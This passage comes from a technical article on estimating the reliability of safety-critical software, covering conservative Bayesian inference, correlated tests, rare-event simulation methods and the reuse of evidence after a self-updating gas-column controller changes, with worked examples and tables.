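*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% in the zero-failure bound means software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that software that passes is 95% likely to meet the bound, because that probability also depends on how common bad software is to begin with. If nearly every interlock from a supplier were bad, many of those that passed would be bad ones that happened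 not to fail during the test.

Bayesian inference takes the starting point into account. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the PFD, and updates it with the test record to get a posterior. But few assessors could defend a complete distribution. They may have reason to be 90% confident that a PFD is below 10⁻⁴, but not know how to spread the other 10% over higher values. If they choose a curve for convenience, they add assumptions that they have no evidence for and that a record with no failures does little to correct.

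Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. For the column's trip, it could go like this:

1. The assessor studies the trip's design and the history of similar trips, and is 90% confident that the PFD is 10⁻⁴ or lower. The assessor says nothing more about the prior.
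2. Engineers test the trip on n independent demands and see no failures.
3. Among all the priors that fit the 90% statement, the assessor finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim, here a PFD no worse than 10⁻³.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that the worst prior in such a case has just two points. The whole 90% sits at 10⁻⁴, where a good trip is least likely to pass every test. The remaining 10% sits just above 10⁻³, where the trip misses the claim but has the best chance of passing anyway. The posterior confidence is:

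(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 failure-free demands, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure bound. Under the same formula, the reduction in testing depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Starting confidence in a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or lower | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
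| 94% | 215 |

An assessor who is 50% confident before testing that the failure is rare enough needs more test demands than the zero-failure bound requires, while one who is already 95% confident needs none. The evidence for that initial confidence therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the test record.

### What a complete prior adds

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a complete prior can contribute to a reliability claim without anyone noticing. They consider claims that software will get through its next 46, 500 or 1,000 demands without failing, each with a stated probability. They compare conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

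| Claim | Failure-free demands with the uniform prior | Failure-free demands with CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90.2% chance of surviving the next 500 | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82.2% chance of surviving the next 1,000 | 4,602 | 51,882 |

They picked the three claims so that the uniform prior would need the same number of demands for each. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. So both assessors begin 99.99% sure that the PFD is above 10⁻⁴. This is much more pessimistic than starting with 90% confidence in the trip, so these figures can't be compared with the 830 demands above.

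The tenfold difference comes from how each prior distributes the 99.99% within its range. The uniform prior spreads it evenly up to 1, so most of it is at values like 0.3 or 0.7, which a few successes rule out. For the claim about 46 demands, the worst prior puts all of it at a PFD of about 0.00024, and it takes tens of thousands of successes to shift it from there. An assessor who uses the uniform prior assumes the even spread, usually without evidence.

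Driverless cars are the best-developed application of CBI. Kalra and Paddock's study for the RAND Corporation (2016) used a US figure of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for human drivers. Under the zero-failure bound, a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that it does better. The formula of Zhao and colleagues lowers this to about 69 million miles for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. In the column, that subsystem would be the trip. They also extended CBI to records with a few failures, because large fleets do have accidents. They argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in how often human drivers take over, a figure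 that some developers report.

### When one test predicts the next

All these calculations assume that tests are independent and that the failure probability stays the same. If the column runs with steady feed gas for 100,000 minutes, about 70 days, those minutes are not 100,000 separate tests and may be closer to one long test.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If this equals the PFD, the tests are independent. If it is 1, every test gives the same result as the first. Software with a PFD of 0.1 would then have a 90% chance of passing any number of tests, because if it passed the first it would pass all the others.

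Even a slight suspicion of such correlation can greatly weaken a reliability claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers software that passes 100,000 tests without a failure and can't be free of faults. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the PFD is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high.

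Beyond some point, more failure-free tests lower the assessor's confidence, because a very long clean record is slightly surprising if the tests are independent. In this example the developers aimed for a PFD of 10⁻⁵, and software at exactly that level has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. Software whose test results are perfectly correlated would pass far more often, even with a much worse PFD. Each further success therefore makes correlation slightly more probable, until its probability has risen from the original 0.35% to 1%, which is all the doubt that 99% confidence allows.

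Two things can stop this decline. If the software might have no faults at all, a clean record never counts against that possibility, so confidence levels off. This helps with very simple protection software, but hardly with a learning controller. A few failures can also help, because software with perfectly correlated test results would have failed every test or none. But the testers then need many more successes to make up for the failures.

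Independence is most plausible when the software returns to the same known state before each demand. Ladkin says protection functions often do this, though engineers have to prove it in each case. He contrasts them with an operating system that a company wants to use in a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 10⁸ hours without failure. An operating system's behavior depends on everything that has happened since it started, so each run from start to shutdown would count as a single test, and future runs would have to draw on the same mix of input histories. Ladkin considers this close to infeasible. The problem is worse for a controller that keeps learning, because restarting it doesn't erase what it has learned.

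### When use differs from the tests

The tests also have to match the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system meets in use. Ladkin shows how even a small mismatch can matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it returns information for technicians and stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave out the time spent in this mode. If the combination occurs in one demand out of a thousand at a customer's plant, the PFD there is at least 10⁻³, even if the supplier's record contains a million successes.

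Even a system's developers may not know which conditions affect it. In another of Ladkin's examples, developers had deliberately tried to keep their software from depending on satellite navigation signals, and they assured assessors that it did not depend on them in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Testers can try to match a profile that stays put, but the column's controller changes its own profile whenever it moves the setpoint.

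### What the log leaves out

A record of no failures is useful only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Ladkin requires that every failure be detected, including those hidden by other failures. For safety equipment this can be hard even in principle. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the answer depends on the model the analysts use. The same problem arises when the column's trip shuts off the steam.

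Their paper focuses on a different gap, logs that count failures without recording their type. A safety monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but this distinction makes no difference to CBI until a failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad suppose that a monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications, and ask how many more it needs before the assessor is 95% confident again. If the assessor knows the type of failure, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more, about a thousand times as many as it needs if the assessor knows only that a failure occurred.

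Knowing the type of failure makes the result harsher because the assessor then has to consider a worse case. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. If the assessor knows only that the software failed, this could be one of the rare failures that even good software makes. Once the type is known, the assessor has to consider that good software's rare failures might nearly all be missed dangers. Such software would almost never raise a false alarm, so this one is strong evidence that the software isn't good. In the example, the assessor can say that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor could set a minimum only for the two types together, no amount of further success would restore the confidence.

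The figures come from an illustrative scenario, but plants keep similar logs. For example, a maintenance system may record "trip fault" both when a trip shuts the column down needlessly and when it fails to respond. The paper's results also hold only between significant software updates or changes in surroundings, which severely limits their use for a controller that updates itself every night.

### Is CBI too pessimistic to use?

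Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires 47,000 demands where a textbook prior needs 4,602, so an engineer with a limited budget may see it as useless. It can even give a worst-case probability of zero that the software will survive the next demands. This happens if the assessor divides the possible probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) into only two ranges and the software then fails once, no matter how many demands it handles successfully. Salako and Muhammad consider it misguided to call this too conservative, because the result reflects how little the assessor could say about the PFD. Evidence that the PFD is very probably small, though not zero, would let the assessor add a third range and get a usable figure. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the CBI result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

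This seems right, and the trip shows that CBI can also require less testing than the zero-failure bound. But an assessor may still be unable to supply the missing evidence. If the doubt is about correlation, or about a type of failure that should never have occurred, more testing may not help at all. A more optimistic prior would give a more favorable result, but only by assuming what the tests were supposed to show.

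CBI can also give an answer that is too optimistic, a danger that gets less attention. It gives the worst case only for a particular claim, model and record, so leaving something out of the model can make the answer too optimistic. This happened to the assessor who did not know the type of failure, and it happens when anyone applies CBI to correlated tests as if they were independent.

Owners can also design a plant so that nobody has to claim ultra-high reliability for its software. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this and cited British nuclear guidelines of the time, in which the assumed PFD for safety-critical software was never below 10⁻⁴. The gas column's trip, for example, needs a PFD of only 10⁻² or 10⁻³, which a few hundred to a few thousand good tests can support.

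## Can simulation estimate failures too rare to observe?

A few thousand simulated demands can test the gas column's pressure trip, but estimating how often the controller lets the pressure reach the trip's limit is harder. Engineers might wait decades to see enough overpressures on the real column to estimate how often this happens. A simulated column runs much faster and can't hurt anyone, but very rare failures can still take too long to appear, and the methods that speed up the search can miss some of the ways the system can fail.

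### The cost of plain simulation

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw random conditions in the proportions in which the plant meets them, run the simulator on each draw and count the failures. For a rare failure with probability p, the standard error after N runs is about 1/√(Np) of p itself. A standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures:

N ≈ 100/p

For p = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives 10⁹ runs, which would take a single processor about 32 years at one second per run. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes plain simulation as very robust but requiring too much computation for routine use, and notes that engineers often use it to check other methods.

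Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) report how long such a check can take in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They simulated a lunar lander with noisy readings of its position and tilt, and counted a failure when it landed outside the pad. Two billion runs took 520 days of sampling time and gave a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to about 1,100 failures and a relative standard error of 3%. Even a 10% error would have required about 46 days, far too long for a controller that changes every night.

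### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability density of case x in real operation and g(x) its density in the sampling. The estimate is:

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all the runs that fail

The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the weight of the case. If the sampling makes a case a thousand times too common, each failure in that case counts as one thousandth of a failure.

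The column's pressure gives an example with a known answer. If the pressure follows a normal curve centred on the original setpoint of 170 kPa, with a standard deviation of 10 kPa, it would exceed a trip limit of 222 kPa for 10⁻⁷ of the time, or about three seconds a year. That fits the assumed 0.1 overpressures a year if each lasts about half a minute. Engineers could instead draw pressures from a normal curve centred on 222 kPa, so that half of the draws exceed the limit. A draw at 222 kPa has a weight of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and one at 232 kPa about 7 × 10⁻⁹. About 600 draws then give a standard error of 10%, compared with a billion for plain simulation.

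Now suppose that a pressure 52 kPa or more below the setpoint is dangerous too. The true probability doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the engineers still get 10⁻⁷, with the same small standard error, because their sampling almost never produces a pressure that low. The method is still unbiased, because such a pressure would get an enormous weight if it were drawn, but it would take around 10²⁵ draws to see one.

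Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found the same error in a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. They tested several ways of choosing the sampling distribution on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. They took the true values from 10⁷ plain runs. One of these ways, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the most dangerous cases so far. Their own method trains a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the system's current state.

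| Simulated system | Failure probability from plain runs | Average error, cross-entropy method | Average error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −54% | −4% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | −22% | −2% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | −18% | −5% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | +63% | +6% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction. Its ten estimates were all about half the true value but differed by only a few percentage points, so an engineer who repeated the calculation could easily have concluded that the estimates were accurate.

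The new method did much better, although the comparison can't show exactly how well. Ten million plain runs contain only about 200 to 660 failures of these systems, so the reference values are uncertain by 4 to 7%. All the runs also used the same simulators, so they tested the sampling but did not test whether a real F-16 would fail at that rate.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no guess about where the failures are. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each of which is likely enough to estimate with a modest number of runs. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ can be the product of six steps of 0.1:

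0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

For the column, it could work like this:

1. Engineers draw 1,000 random cases and sort them by pressure. The top 100 lie above about 183 kPa, so the probability of exceeding that level is about 0.1.
2. Starting from those 100 cases, they make small random changes to the conditions and reject any change that takes the pressure back below 183 kPa. A further rule keeps likely conditions more common than unlikely ones. They continue until they again have 1,000 cases.
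3. The top 100 of these set the next level, at about 193 kPa. Repeating the process gives levels of about 201, 207, 213 and 218 kPa. The probability of exceeding the last one is 10⁻⁶.

This takes about 5,500 runs but is less accurate than plain simulation with 100 million runs, which would have a standard error of 10%. If the cases in each step were independent, the standard error would be about 9.5% per step and about 23% for all six combined. The real error is larger because each new case is a modified copy of an earlier one. In one of Zuev's examples, 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the true value was 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high but close enough for most safety decisions.

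The method works badly when the most common failure gives little warning. If a valve works perfectly until it jams, nothing shows which cases are close to failing, as a steadily climbing pressure would. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, tested a mathematical example with two failure modes. The rarer failure gives an early warning and the more common one hardly any, so the cases tend to move towards the rarer failure and away from the more common one.

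They repeated the procedure 10,000 times, with about 4,500 runs each time. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 million plain runs. But a single estimate was typically wrong by a factor of nearly 80. The rarer failure has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so anyone who found only that failure would report a risk about 100 times too low. The average was accurate because a minority of estimates were far too high, which doesn't help an engineer who does the calculation once.

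Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the conditions into groups by direction and keep some cases in every group. This reduced the typical error to a factor of about three when the division was suitable, but hardly changed it otherwise. Choosing a suitable division requires some idea of where the failures are, which the original method was supposed to make unnecessary. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) makes the related objection that the method's results contain no information about wrong directions the search may have taken.

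### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who want to fix a system before deploying it may find examples of realistic failures more useful than a total probability of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft. It scores points for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. Because the score adds up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, the highest-scoring failure is the single most probable sequence that ends in failure.

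They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A variant looks for sequences in which a new version fails and an older one does not, which could be useful for a plant whose controller has just changed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the search to software that predicts an aircraft's path. They found more failures, and more likely ones, than with the methods they compared it to.

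The number of failures found says almost nothing about how often they would happen, because the algorithm steers towards them. If it causes a failure in half of its runs, that measures the algorithm's skill. Nor is the probability of the most likely sequence a substitute. Suppose a simulation of the column has 20 steps, the feed gas surges at each step with probability 0.1, and the column fails if there are six or more surges. The most likely failing sequences have exactly six surges, and each has this probability:

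0.1⁶ × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷

But there are 38,760 ways to place six surges among 20 steps, and sequences with more than six surges also cause failure. The column therefore fails in about 1.1% of runs, which is about 49,000 times the probability of the single most likely failure sequence.

A similar gap remains in tests of industrial robots. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated tests of learned robot controllers near the boundary between success and failure, and models how the risk of failure depends on conditions. A factory can use this model to identify conditions to avoid, but to estimate a failure rate it also has to know how often each condition occurs.

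### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory uses the near misses in a record to estimate something worse than anything the record contains. It applies to the largest of many independent readings that all come from the same distribution. If these maxima, suitably scaled, settle into a stable distribution at all, it must belong to one family, the generalized extreme value distribution. The chance that a maximum exceeds x is then:

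1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape, which determines how quickly large values become rare. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of road crashes. Analysts measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, fit the distribution to the shortest times, and calculate the chance that it falls to zero, meaning a crash.

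For the column, engineers could fit the distribution to each month's highest pressure. Suppose they get μ = 201 kPa and σ = 4.4 kPa. The estimated number of months a year in which the pressure exceeds the trip's limit of 222 kPa then depends heavily on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Months a year with a peak above 222 kPa |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.000002 |
| −0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |

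A negative shape implies a maximum possible pressure, which is 223 kPa for ξ = −0.2, so the curve gives very little probability to pressures above the trip's limit. Five years of monthly peaks provide only 60 readings, often too few to tell these shapes apart. The estimate could therefore be anything from one overpressure every four years to one every 430,000 years.

The main assumption is that near misses and failures have the same causes. Peaks caused by ordinary feed changes provide no information about a blocked outlet that has never occurred. A learning controller adds another problem because each time it moves the setpoint, it changes the distribution of the peaks. The theory's assumptions may not hold in most practical cases, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

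### Scenario tests need frequencies

Developers of driverless cars often test them on selected dangerous scenarios because random driving rarely produces them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that developers can't yet use this practice to determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Covering every scenario on a list shows which conditions developers have tried, but doesn't give a probability of failure.

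To get one, they have to multiply the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, and add up the results. Suppose the column loses its cooling in one hour out of 10,000 and overheats in 1% of those hours. Feed changes happen in one hour out of 100 and cause overheating in 0.001% of them. The total is:

0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.00001 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

If testers simply ran 1,000 tests of each type and counted the failures, they would get a failure rate of about 0.5%, but that rate would depend on the mix of tests they chose and would not estimate how often the column fails in operation.

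Selected scenarios are not always better for finding faults either. Suppose testers divide their tests equally among 100 types of scenario, so that each type gets 1%, and a fault shows up in only one type. Selected scenarios would trigger the fault ten times as often as random operation if that type makes up 0.1% of real operation, but only a tenth as often if it makes up 10%. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Testers could remove many such faults without making the system noticeably safer.

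### The gap between simulator and plant

All these estimates hold only for the physics, scenarios and interactions that the simulator contains. A simulator that included just one of the column's two controllers, for example, would show the pressure settling every time, and more runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

Suppose the column is in danger only if a feed surge and a loss of cooling happen in the same hour, and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴ an hour. A simulator that treats them as independent gives a joint probability of 10⁻⁸ an hour. With importance sampling that makes each upset happen in half the runs, 30,000 runs give this answer with a standard error of 1%. But in the real plant, the feed valve and the cooling pump share an electrical supply, and 1% of feed surges come from a voltage dip that also stops the pump. The true probability is about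 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ an hour, a hundred times the simulator's estimate and far outside its error bars.

He and colleagues separate these errors in an upper limit on the real risk:

real risk ≤ simulated estimate + statistical error + system gap + environment gap

The system gap is the effect of differences between the simulated and real machines, and the environment gap is the effect of differences between their surroundings. In the example, the simulated estimate is 10⁻⁸ with a statistical error of about 10⁻¹⁰, but the missing electrical link adds almost 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling and subset simulation reduce only the statistical error, which was already the smallest term.

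Proving that a complex system never fails is usually infeasible, so He and colleagues propose proving that the total stays below an agreed threshold, an approach called provable probabilistic safety. Developers would use formal proof for the conditions where it is feasible and sampling for the rest. This is a sensible way to set out the problem because it requires developers to quantify each gap. But the gaps depend on how the real system behaves, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are hard to calculate. They would also require a new proof after every software update, and they know of no effective solution for updates in practice so far.

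Operating data can narrow the gaps between a simulator and the real plant for anything that happens often, such as sensor noise, valve response times and everyday changes in the feed. Zhao and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate a check on a driving simulator. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. These results give only 83% confidence, and 2,000 more simulated runs raise it to 91%. The simulator passes after its developers improve it.

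They then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 percentage points. That margin covers only statistical error, not any difference between the simulator and the road. The check allowed that difference to be as large as two percentage points, about 14 times the margin.

The check is much weaker for rare failures. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁷, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and neither will a few thousand simulated ones. Both estimates will then be zero, even if the simulator is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development.

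Validation would fail to reveal the missing electrical link for the same reason. In a typical year, the plant's records would show about one feed surge and one loss of cooling, as the simulator predicts. The shared supply would cause both at once only about once in 114 years. Engineers are more likely to find the link by tracing what the valve and the pump have in common, or by interrupting the supply during a shutdown. They can then add it to the simulator and repeat the calculation.

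Aviation has gone further than most industries in comparing simulation with real operation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers built their models of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. When air traffic controllers are directing both aircraft, the models generate the two paths together because the paths depend on each other. For ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the developers also flew 279 scripted encounters, used the results to correct their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. A nine-month trial in ordinary operation then showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks nearby aircraft still needed changes.

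## What is past evidence worth once the system has changed itself?

Trials often lead engineers to change the software, and the new version has no record of its own. The gas column's controller changes itself every night. If a version runs for 24 hours without a failure, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 3/24 = 0.125 an hour, or one failure every eight hours. The column's estimate allows for only 0.1 overpressures a year. After ten years without a failure, the owner would have one day of evidence for each of about 3,650 versions.

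Engineers could ignore the changes and count all ten years of operation, or discard everything before last night. IEC 61508 favours discarding, since it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Their paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argues that this is too strict, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) cautions that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. Assessors can still use some of the old data if they state how sure they are that the change did not make the system worse.

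### The price of 1% doubt

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what such a statement is worth. Its method can be applied to the column by counting each sharp change in the feed gas as a demand on the controller, which fails if the pressure reaches the trip's limit. The assessor knows that the old version's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 10⁻³, which at 100 feed changes a year gives the usual 0.1 overpressures a year. The assessor is also 99% sure that the new version is no worse.

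The assessor knows nothing about the remaining 1%, so the worst case is a version that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The doubt alone contributes 0.01, ten times the old figure.

Testing quickly reduces this, because a version that always fails would fail the first test. To do harm after 100 failure-free demands, a worse version with PFD z has to pass all 100 and then fail on the next one. The probability of that is:

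0.01 × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰ × z

| PFD of the worse version (z) | Chance of passing 100 demands | Chance that the version is this bad, passes and then fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.00000003 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 0.002 | 82% | 0.000016 |

The expression is largest at z = 1/101, where it equals 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The version had a probability of about 0.90 of passing, and the assessor now knows that it passed, so the doubt can add at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.90 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.04 × 10⁻³, and the exact formula of Littlewood and colleagues gives the same figure.

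A hundred good tests therefore almost eliminate the doubt, but only if they test the new version. The real column takes a year to go through 100 feed changes, and about three in four nightly versions would be replaced before a feed change occurred. The tests would have to run on a simulator, which doesn't fully match the plant.

The 99% figure also needs evidence. Littlewood and colleagues chose their example figures arbitrarily and knew of no case where anyone had quantified such a belief. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. With 50%, the same 100 tests leave a PFD of up to 0.0038, nearly four times the old PFD. To show from the record alone that fewer than 1% of updates do harm, engineers would need about 300 past updates, none of them harmful, and tests sensitive enough to detect harm.

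Some changes justify more confidence than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can only trigger the safety action. The new system misses only dangerous situations that the old one also missed, so the change can hardly do harm unless the addition introduces a fault. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can improve the controller's response to one disturbance and worsen its response to another.

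Doubt about the controller's safety also accumulates with each update. If each nightly update independently has a 1% chance of making the controller worse, the chance that none of a year's updates makes it worse is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. Comparing each version only with the previous one does little to help, because small increases in risk can add up. If the check allows a relative increase of up to 1% in the probability of failure on demand (PFD) each night, the PFD could grow about 38-fold in a year without any version failing the check. Engineers should compare every version with the same well-tested reference version.

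Strigini (2025) applies similar arithmetic to claims that engineers make before a system enters service. Suppose they claim a mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, but there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻². The overall probability of a mishap is then about 10⁻³ per mission, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can fail.

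Strigini's remedy is to add a backup claim that limits the probability even if the main argument is wrong. If other facts show that this limit is 10⁻⁴, the total falls to about 10⁻⁵. For the column, fixed limits on the controller's outputs might ensure that even a bad version fails on no more than one feed change in ten. Before any testing, the doubt would then add 0.001 to the probability of failure instead of 0.01.

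### What the old record can still add

Because "no worse" includes "exactly as bad", no number of failure-free tests can bring the new version's estimated PFD below 10⁻³ in the example. For a lower estimate, the assessor needs reason to think that the old version's PFD was much lower than 10⁻³. In one of the examples from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 50% confident that the old system had no faults at all and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the estimated PFD falls to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. This reasoning could help in assessing a replacement for the column's trip, but it would hardly help with a learning controller.

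Using the old version's whole probability distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In another example, the old system's PFD averages about 10⁻³. After 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system, the borrowed prior gives a PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁶, but the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high. The borrowed prior underestimates the chance that a bad old version was improved just enough to pass the tests.

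A longer record from before a change can reduce confidence in the changed system. Salako and colleagues consider a driverless car that moves to a second city. Their formulas apply equally to a new software version. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers in each city, and 95% confident that it is no less safe in the second city than in the first. The formula gives these results before the car has driven in the second city.

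| Miles without a death in the first city | Confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in the second |
|---|---|
| A few | 89% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 7.55 billion | 89% |

The 5% doubt includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city but worse than human drivers in the second. A very long clean record makes it more probable that the car is almost perfect in the first city, so this combination becomes more probable too. Only evidence about the second city, or about how the two cities are related, can rule the combination out.

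*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much new evidence old evidence can replace. In its example, a car stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer, and dangerous conditions fall from 14% of driving scenarios to 9%. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

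This result doesn't yet apply to a controller that rewrites itself, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Even a change in a system's surroundings can be dangerous. Littlewood and colleagues recall that the Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in the mistaken belief that the new conditions would be no more demanding.

If a system improves as it learns, engineers can fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to its falling failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends such models where failures are common enough to show a trend, at least as a source of prior beliefs about the current version. Overpressures on the column are too rare to show one.

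### Deploying a little at a time

Owners can limit the harm from a mistaken assessment by starting small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while tests before certification might supply only 1,000. But the first decision has to cover only a small fleet's first six months, and those months then provide evidence for the next six.

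Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this idea into a calculation. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, let u be the chance that it would nevertheless have survived its operation so far. For a future period k times as long as the past, the probability of no mishap is:

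(P + (1 − P) × uᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × u)

The assessor doesn't know u, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7, and one clean year supports 95% confidence that the next five will also be clean, as long as the number of machines stays the same. If the fleet instead grows at a steady rate from zero, it completes the same amount of future operation in less calendar time.

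| Starting confidence in no dangerous fault | Future operation covered with 95% confidence, as a multiple of the past | The same in calendar time, for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 100 | 9 |

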